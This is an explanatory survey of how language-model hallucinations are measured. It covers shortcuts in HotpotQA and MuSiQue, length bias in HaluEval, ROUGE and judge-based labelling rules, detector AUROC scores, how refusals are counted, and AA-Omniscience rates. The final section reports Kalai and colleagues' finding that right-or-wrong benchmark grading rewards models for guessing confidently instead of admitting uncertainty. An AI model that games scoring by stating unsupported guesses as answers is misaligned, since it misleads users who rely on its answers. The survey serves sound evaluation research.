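Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that cannot combine facts because it scores each sentence separately. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of the questions, against 5% for random choice. They also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with ten options per question. A system given the question and options but no text got 68% right, and one also given the text got 70%. The wrong options were random names from the paragraphs, so many were probably the wrong type of answer. More carefully chosen options would have been harder to guess from.

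Min, Wallace and colleagues had a system read each of the ten paragraphs separately and answer from the one that looked most promising. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the official leaderboard at the time. They also tested graduate students, who answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. Another group, who didn't get the paragraph with the linking fact, still scored 82.1.

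To find out why, the researchers went through 100 bridge questions by hand.

| Why one paragraph is or isn't enough | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs are necessary | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, when the distractors mention several universities | 27% |
| The distractors are weak | The government post of the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film, when only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a post | 35% |
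| Part of the question is redundant | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures, which had only one founder | 26% |
| The question asks for a single fact | The release date of an album by Poison | 8% |
| The stored answer is wrong or ambiguous | – | 4% |

Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of questions needed just one of the two paragraphs. The figures differ partly because Min, Wallace and colleagues counted questions that are easy only when the other eight paragraphs contain no competing answer.

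In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested whether systems take an available shortcut by adding decoy paragraphs. One question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by a football statistics body in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and a system can find it by looking for the vote, without working out who the father is. Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph with the answer, changed the names to make it about someone else, and changed the award to "World's Best Defender". The original answer was still correct, and in 50 examples they checked, no decoy contradicted it.

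These decoys lowered a standard system's exact-match score from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96% of the cases where a decoy turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from an added paragraph, which is good evidence that the system had been matching words. Training on examples with decoys brought the score back up to 37.7, so the system could learn to resist this kind of decoy.

The Malfunkshun question has a shortcut too. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* describes Andrew Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone" and says that he died in 1990, so a reader could answer from that paragraph alone.

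These studies used small systems trained on HotpotQA, and today's language models may well read all ten paragraphs properly, but the finding about the questions still applies. In the distractor setting, a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can combine facts, because most bridge questions don't require it. In the closed-book setting, there are no weak distractors to help the model, so the questions in the second row of the table also require two facts, as those in the first row do. Together they make up about 62% of bridge questions. The redundant and single-fact questions are easy in either setting.

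### MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues designed the MuSiQue dataset to prevent these shortcuts. They started with single-fact questions from five existing datasets, including the 2016 version of SQuAD, and joined two questions when the answer to the first appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Some questions chain three or four facts.

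Before joining a pair of questions, the researchers removed the linking name from the second question and had trained systems try to answer it. If the systems did too well, the second question didn't depend on the first, and the researchers threw the pair out. They also dropped pairs in which a system could answer the first question without seeing its paragraph. Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that hold the answers to other questions in the collection, so a system can't spot the useful paragraphs by their style.

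A system that reads only one paragraph had an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, one of its successors. Without the filtering step used to build MuSiQue, the system would have scored 59.2 there, so most of the drop comes from that step. 2WikiMultihopQA, another successor, is more vulnerable to systems that never see the question. One that saw only the paragraphs scored 50.1 on it, compared with 18.4 on HotpotQA and 3.4 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is also harder for people, who scored 78.0. They must have lost some of the other 22 points to ambiguous questions or awkward reference answers, and a model would lose points on those too.

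A second version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable twin, which has the same wording but comes with paragraphs that lack the answer to one of the steps. A system earns credit only if it recognises which twin has an answer and which doesn't. Under this rule, the one-paragraph system's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 45, so some of the twins are mislabelled, as some questions in SQuAD 2.0 are.

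The filters depended on the systems of 2021, which had learned far fewer facts than current language models. A model today may have learned in training who succeeded Nujoma, in which case a right answer is no evidence that it used the paragraphs. MuSiQue still has an advantage for diagnosing errors because it stores the intermediate questions and their answers, as *ConRAG* (2026) describes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable development questions and separately on 512 of the single steps. Researchers need this comparison to distinguish missing facts from failures to connect facts.

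### Answers that go out of date

One example from Yang and colleagues is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament, and the player is Buddy Hield. The reference answer is the Sacramento Kings, his team in the October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Hield left Sacramento for the Indiana Pacers in 2022 and has changed teams again since.

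The test works as intended when a model is given the 2017 paragraph, because the model should still answer "Sacramento Kings". In a closed-book test, a model loses the point if it names a later team instead of repeating the 2017 answer. Models with live web search have the same problem. On questions like this, a newer model can appear to hallucinate more than an older one because its training data includes the later team.

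Only questions about things that change can have outdated reference answers, and a question in the present tense is often one of these. The question about Wood's former band is safe because the answer will always be Malfunkshun. Researchers who use HotpotQA closed-book could remove the time-sensitive questions or add "as of October 2017" to the prompt. Otherwise, they will count some correct answers as errors.

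### HaluEval and planted errors

HaluEval tests whether models can recognise false answers. For this test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA's training set and gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and the relevant text. They told it to write a plausible false answer in one of four ways: misunderstanding the question, contradicting the text, being too general or too specific, or drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

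ChatGPT wrote two false answers per question, using two styles of prompt, and then chose the more convincing one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the data depends on how well ChatGPT followed these instructions. In the test, a model is given a question with either the right or the false answer, picked at random, and must classify whether the answer contains a hallucination.

Random guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT's score of 62.6% rose to 76.8% when it was given the relevant text from Wikipedia, and fell to 59.6% when it had to write out its reasoning first. Claude 2 had the highest score without help, at 69.8%. The small open model Alpaca scored 6.7%, so far below chance that it probably wasn't giving usable verdicts.

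A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. ChatGPT's 62.6% means about 3,740 mistakes on 10,000 questions, and Li and colleagues report that 3,109 of these were false answers it failed to catch. If half the answers it saw were false, it accepted most answers of both kinds: about 62% of the false ones and about 87% of the correct ones.

HaluEval tests whether a model can detect planted errors, which is a different task from avoiding errors in its own answers. A model that can't answer who opened the Royal Spa Centre can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but HaluEval requires it to judge whether a given answer is hallucinated. A model may also reject the planted answer "Labour Party" but give a different wrong answer when it has to write its own. ChatGPT generated the planted errors in 2023 when prompted to write wrong answers, so they may not resemble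 the mistakes another model makes when asked for a correct one.

The false answers are also too long, which is a more basic flaw. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports that they average 66 characters, compared with 14 for the right answers. About 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones do. Li and colleagues had told ChatGPT to make the false answers no more than about five words longer than the right ones. Many right answers are a single name, so even this limit allowed false answers to be several times longer, and ChatGPT seems to have often exceeded it.

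Given these figures, a rule that labels every answer under 25 characters true and every other answer false would be right about 92% of the time on an even mix of true and false answers, without using the question. That is far better than any model Li and colleagues tested. A high score on HaluEval's HotpotQA questions may therefore reflect a preference for short answers, particularly if the model or detector was trained on similar examples.

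*Chainpoll* argues that success of this kind would not carry over to natural hallucinations, which may be slightly too strong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers that two small open models wrote themselves, on three other question sets, and found that wrong answers tended to be longer there too. Length alone did about as well as some elaborate detection methods. So length is somewhat informative about real errors, but the signal is much stronger in HaluEval than in ordinary use.

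Researchers now use the name HaluEval for several different measurements. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, keeps the original task and reports the percentage of verdicts that are correct. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, gives the model the question and the supporting text and has it write its own answer without seeing the planted one. This avoids the problem with length, since the detector judges answers the model wrote itself. HaluEval 2.0 is a separate set of 8,770 questions in fields such as medicine and finance. According to Bang and colleagues, its score is the share of false statements in a model's own responses, along with the share of responses that contain at least one, so a higher number is worse, unlike in *aiXamine*.

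## How a short answer is labelled as a hallucination

HaluEval's false answers come with labels because ChatGPT wrote them to be false. When a model answers SQuAD or HotpotQA questions in its own words, the answers must be labelled afterwards. Checking thousands of them by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a program compare each one with the reference answer. The reference is often a single word or name, while a chatbot tends to reply in a sentence, and this mismatch causes many labelling errors.

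### Counting shared words

Exact match requires the model's answer to be identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. For the question about Andrew Wood's former band, the reference is "Malfunkshun". A model that answers "The band was Malfunkshun, an alternative rock group" is right but gets an exact match score of 0.

Token F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall, both counted in words. The answer has six words without its articles, and one of them matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and token F1 is 2 × 1/6 × 1 ÷ (1/6 + 1), or about 0.29.

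ROUGE-L, originally designed for summaries, also takes word order into account. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates precision and recall from its length. It normally counts articles, so precision here is 1/8, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is about 0.22. Researchers label any answer below a cut-off, commonly 0.3, as a hallucination, so this answer would be labelled as one even though it is true.

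The same thing happens to most full sentences. If the reference is one word, and an answer of n words contains it once, then

ROUGE-L = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

When the reference is a single word, a correct five-word answer that contains it has a ROUGE F1 score of 0.33, and a six-word one has 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, a correct answer longer than five words is therefore labelled as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", which scores 0.15 against the reference "1813". Penalties for length were the most frequent kind of ROUGE error in that study.

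Word overlap can also favour a wrong answer. In another of the study's examples, a model says that season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes", and the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.5 and the answer counts as correct. But a synonym scores 0, as when a model answers "elevation" to a question about what a topographic map shows and the reference is "relief".

### Cut-offs in published work

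Researchers have not settled on one cut-off for labelling a short answer as a hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri et al. (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, describe the rules used in several 2024 papers, including those by Qiu and Miikkulainen, Yin et al., Chen et al. and Duan et al. Liu, Liu et al. (2025), in *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents*, use another rule for SQuAD questions, averaging word-overlap F1 and ROUGE-L.

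| Paper | When an answer counts as correct | Label for the Malfunkshun answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Hallucination |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | ROUGE-L of 0.3 or more | Hallucination |
| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L of 0.5 or more (0.3 in a side test) | Hallucination |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5; separately, embedding similarity above 0.9 | Hallucination under ROUGE-L |
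| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L, or alternatively embedding similarity, above 0.5 | Hallucination under ROUGE-L |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Average of F1 and ROUGE-L of 0.5 or more | Hallucination |
| *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* | Contains the reference, or has ROUGE-L above 0.6 and entailment-based similarity above 0.85 | Correct |

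Even the choice between "above 0.5" and "0.5 or more" as the threshold can change a label. The answer "23 episodes" scores exactly 0.5, so it is correct under Yin and colleagues' rule but a hallucination under the rule Chen and colleagues use.

Checking whether the answer contains the reference solves the problem of long answers, but it can mark a wrong answer as correct. If the reference is "Malfunkshun", the answer "It was Pearl Jam, not Malfunkshun" is wrong but passes the check.

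### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity is meant to match different wordings of the same answer. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore, a well-known variant, compares the texts word by word. These methods can match "elevation" with "relief", but two rock bands or two nearby years also have similar embeddings, so a wrong answer of the right type can score well.

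Textual entailment is stricter. A classifier takes the reference as a premise and the answer as a conclusion, and returns the probability that the conclusion follows. The word "Malfunkshun" doesn't imply that the band played alternative rock, so the example answer is likely to fail. A classifier given only the reference can't distinguish true extra details from false ones.

A model judge is a language model that takes instructions, the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a label. It can recognise paraphrases and use information from its training to check extra details. Whether it does so depends largely on the instructions.

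### 900 answers labelled by people

Valjakka and colleagues tested all these kinds of rules against human labels. They took about 100 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300, giving 900 answers.

A short answer can be labelled as a hallucination under either of two criteria. R is the reference, c is a claim in the answer, and R ⊨ c means that R supports c.

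unfaithful to the reference: for at least one c, R ⊭ c

factually incorrect: for at least one c, R ⊨ not-c, or c is specific, checkable and false

An answer is unfaithful if it makes a claim that the reference doesn't mention, but such a claim makes the answer factually incorrect only if it is false. A right answer that adds a true claim missing from the reference therefore counts as unfaithful but not as factually incorrect.

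| Answer to the question about Wood's band | ROUGE-L | Unfaithful to the reference | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | 1.00 | No | No |
| The band was Malfunkshun, an alternative rock group | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| Malfunkshun, from London | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Pearl Jam | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The third answer contains an error, because Malfunkshun came from Washington state. With a cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks that answer as correct and marks the second answer, which is true, as incorrect.

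To apply the factual criterion, the human annotators compared each answer with the reference and searched the web if the reference didn't settle a claim. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of the 300 (90.3%).

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

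Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given how often each annotator used each label, the annotators would have agreed on about half the answers by chance, so kappa is about (0.903 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.81.

The first annotator labelled 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers as hallucinations, compared with 30.3% for TriviaQA and 30.6% for TruthfulQA. The models were small ones from 2024, and the researchers chose the sample to compare labelling rules rather than to estimate how often models hallucinate. Still, the HotpotQA figure suggests that two-document questions are hard for a small model answering from memory.

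The next table gives each rule's kappa with the first annotator. The "best cut-off" is the one that fitted the human labels best, so a researcher would need human labels to find it.

| Labelling rule | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, best cut-off | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore, best cut-off | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Entailment, cut-off 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
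| Entailment, best cut-off | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, told to judge faithfulness | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, told to judge correctness | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to judge faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to judge correctness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to judge faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to judge correctness | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

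The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 to 0.5 used in published work. At that level, an answer can pass with almost any shared wording, and the rule missed 197 of the 401 answers the annotator had labelled as hallucinations. No single cut-off works well, because a high one rejects long correct answers and a low one accepts wrong answers.

Entailment with the usual cut-off of 0.5 labelled 863 of the 900 answers as hallucinations, more than twice as many as the annotator did. It missed only six real hallucinations because it flagged nearly every answer.

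### What the judge is told

Valjakka and colleagues gave the same judges different instructions. In the faithfulness prompt, they defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. In the correctness prompt, they stated that absence from the reference is not contradiction, and that extra details count as hallucinations only if they are false.

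With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers (99%) as hallucinations, while the annotator labelled 153. Its agreement with the annotator was close to chance (kappa 0.02), so its labels were almost useless as a measure of correctness. With the correctness prompt, it labelled 176 of the same answers (59%) as hallucinations, and kappa rose to 0.62.

Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less. On Mistral's answers, its kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.71, and the share it labelled as hallucinations fell from 54% to 52%. It seems to have applied something close to the correctness criterion even when told to judge faithfulness. The researchers don't know why, but the contrast shows that a strong judge can interpret an instruction unexpectedly.

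The correctness prompt was also longer and contained a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.71 with the short correctness prompt and 0.74 with the long one, compared with 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the long one. The improvement therefore came from the change in definition, and the decision tree added very little.

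They also removed the extra details from a set of answers and ran the faithfulness prompt again. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that extra details, though true, caused many of the wrong flags.

A better definition of hallucination doesn't make a weak judge accurate. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral's answers with the correctness prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations, up from 43 with the faithfulness prompt. It had labelled six simple test cases correctly with the correctness prompt, so it could follow the rule in easy cases but not reliably on real answers.

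The study covers only English answers from three small models. One person assigned most of the human labels and will have made some mistakes. A token limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, mostly those to TruthfulQA questions, and the annotators labelled these incomplete answers as they stood.

Judges did worse on these truncated answers, and on long answers generally. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A judge that is reliable on short answers may therefore be much less reliable on a paragraph.

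Faithfulness is the right criterion for SQuAD 2.0 and other grounded tests. To apply it, the judge needs to see the source paragraph, because a one-word reference answer leaves out most of what the paragraph supports.

### Errors that judges share

Language-model judges are most reliable when a question has only one acceptable answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared a GPT-5 judge with a fixed program on 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of them. HotpotQA's names and dates are nearly as simple to judge, but a model can still give an answer that is less specific than the reference, or an equally good alternative.

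Automated judges tend to be strict about vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, an automated judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. GPT-4o's error rate was 37.9% by the judge's labels and 28.0% by the human labels.

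*CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, found judges sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. They rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. But together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Judges that are lenient on the strongest models make those models look better than they are. Riddles probably have more acceptable answers than HotpotQA questions, so the share of wrongly rejected alternatives may be lower for HotpotQA.

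Using several judges is of limited help because they can make the same errors. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of theirs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges make, such as rejecting a correct answer because the reference omits it. Removing the reference doesn't solve this, because judges then tend to accept too many wrong answers.

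Even so, language-model judges are generally better than the alternatives. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of hallucination measures on four datasets, with outputs from 37 language models and five ways of generating text. Many of the measures often disagreed with people, and using a language model as the judge, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall. The measures also didn't consistently show larger models doing better, which could be because larger models aren't consistently better or because the measures are faulty.

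### Testing hallucination detectors

Labelled answers are also used to test hallucination detectors, which score each answer by how likely it is to be a hallucination. One detector, perplexity, measures how low the probabilities were that the model assigned to the words in its answer. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Researchers then label the answers by one of the rules above and check whether the hallucinations got higher scores.

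The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four pairings of a hallucination with a correct answer, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

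Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). On this measure, random guessing scores roughly the share of answers that are hallucinations. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) reports AUC-PR of 0.83 and 0.84 on HotpotQA for its detector with two small models. If these models hallucinated as often as those in Valjakka and colleagues' study, guessing would score about 0.72, and the detector would beat it by only about 0.11 to 0.12.

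Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label which HotpotQA answers were hallucinations, and the detector also uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare facts. If the model makes the same mistakes in both roles, the detector's mistakes are counted as correct.

A detector's score is reliable only to the extent that the labels are. If the labelling rule marks long answers as hallucinations, a detector can score well by picking out long answers.

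### Detectors that found long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* showed that this had happened. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions from SQuAD (without the paragraphs), TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which is based on Natural Questions. They labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge's prompt included an example in which a correct answer with extra detail counted as correct.

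The two rules gave very different hallucination rates. For Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, the rate was 92.2% by ROUGE-L and 61.0% by the judge. The detectors' scores on these answers also changed.

| Detector, for Mistral on NQ-Open | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
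| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary between answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank (how spread out the internal states are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is not far above guessing. The drop of 0.268 is 31% of the original score, but the paper gives it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy's score fell the least.

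With ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone (the last row) beat every method in the table, because ROUGE-L marks long answers down. Eigenscore correlated strongly with length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its apparent success probably came from the same bias. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without adding any information, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

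With the judge's labels, length was no longer the best detector of hallucinations, but it still beat perplexity. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across the three datasets. Semantic entropy did slightly better than length, at 0.732, and Eigenscore did slightly worse, at 0.694.

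The drops were smaller for Llama. With the judge's labels, its average AUROC over the three datasets rose slightly for perplexity and semantic entropy and fell for Eigenscore and eRank. Mistral's scores probably fell more because it wrote longer answers, as it also did for Valjakka and colleagues. The paper's largest drops are all for Mistral, but other researchers who test detectors on wordy answers could have the same problem.

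Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to check the labels given by ROUGE-L and the judge. ROUGE-L caught 95.7% of the hallucinations (its recall), but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations (its precision). The judge had the same recall and a precision of 73.6%. The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L's precision on a random sample would probably be higher.

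The judge's labels also count refusals as hallucinations, which Valjakka and colleagues' criteria do not. This matters most for Llama on SQuAD with example answers in the prompt, where 924 of 4,150 responses were refusals. The hallucination rate was 81.7%, but would have been about 59% if refusals had not been counted as hallucinations. A detector tested on these labels gets credit for flagging responses like "I don't know", which are trivial to recognise.

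Later work suggests that answer length is not always such a strong baseline. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors on ten models and eight datasets, with labels from a GPT-4.1-nano judge. Their own detector, which uses the model's uncertainty about each word, beat answer length in 85% of the comparisons. They calibrated it on the test answers, which may have raised its score slightly. But the AUROC gap of about 0.085 is probably too large for that to explain, so at least some detectors measure more than length when the labels don't depend on it.

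## How refusals, guesses and stated confidence are scored

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the same set of responses can produce very different hallucination rates depending on how researchers choose to count those questions.

### Four rates from one set of responses

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40.

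| Hallucination rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers ÷ attempted questions | 40% | 17% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |
| (Wrong answers + refusals) ÷ all questions | 40% | 50% |

Dividing the number of false answers by the total number of questions gives the chance that someone who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. Dividing by attempted questions gives the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which a user needs to know to decide whether to trust it. FActScore also leaves out prompts that a model declines. Dividing by the questions the model didn't get right measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

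Counting refusals as hallucinations reverses the ranking. The hallucination rate becomes 100% minus accuracy, so Model B looks worse even though it gave a quarter as many false answers. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals this way. This rate is a reasonable measure of unhelpfulness, but a model that answers "I don't know" has made no false claim about the question.

The same set of responses can also give different error rates depending on whether claims or whole responses are counted. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates for four models from 2024 and 2025. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-main, the figures were 9.6% and 11.6%, which are 26% and 44% lower.

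### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates the hallucination rate in its closed-book test AA-Omniscience by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

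Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The firm's formula is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rates of leading models varied widely in late 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Carbon at 4% with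 medium effort, so the effort setting can make a large difference.

These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But it also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions.

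The firm's net score, called the Omniscience Index in 2025, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Model A would score 20 and Model B 40. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing this by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to Astra's 59%.

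A model can have a high rate but few wrong answers because the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that knows more has fewer of these questions, and they are probably the hardest ones. If Model A answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last one, its rate would be 100%.

A model with a low rate can also give many wrong answers. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. But Haiku got only 16% of all questions right and answered about 22% wrong. Among the answers graded fully right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. In the current version, the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

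The net score also produces an odd result for a model that declines every question. Such a model would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Artificial Analysis' overall index, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately instead of relying on a single number. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under these weights, Model A would contribute 6 points to the index, Model B 9, and a model that always declined 5.

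### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while declining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average unless p is 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to guess because developers tune and select them by these scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", unlike SQuAD 2.0.

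In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

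Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model so. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets t = L ÷ (1 + L) and solves for L:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip.)

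| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

The two models tie at t = 0.25, where each error loses a third of a point. If they did equally well on the 60 questions that Model B attempted, Model A must have got 10 of the other 40 right, or 25%. Guessing on those questions was worthwhile only if a 25% chance of being right was good enough.

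The table scores fixed responses, but a model told the penalty can change which questions it attempts. Kalai and colleagues call a test with a stated penalty an open rubric. To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, they tested four models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered each question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't.

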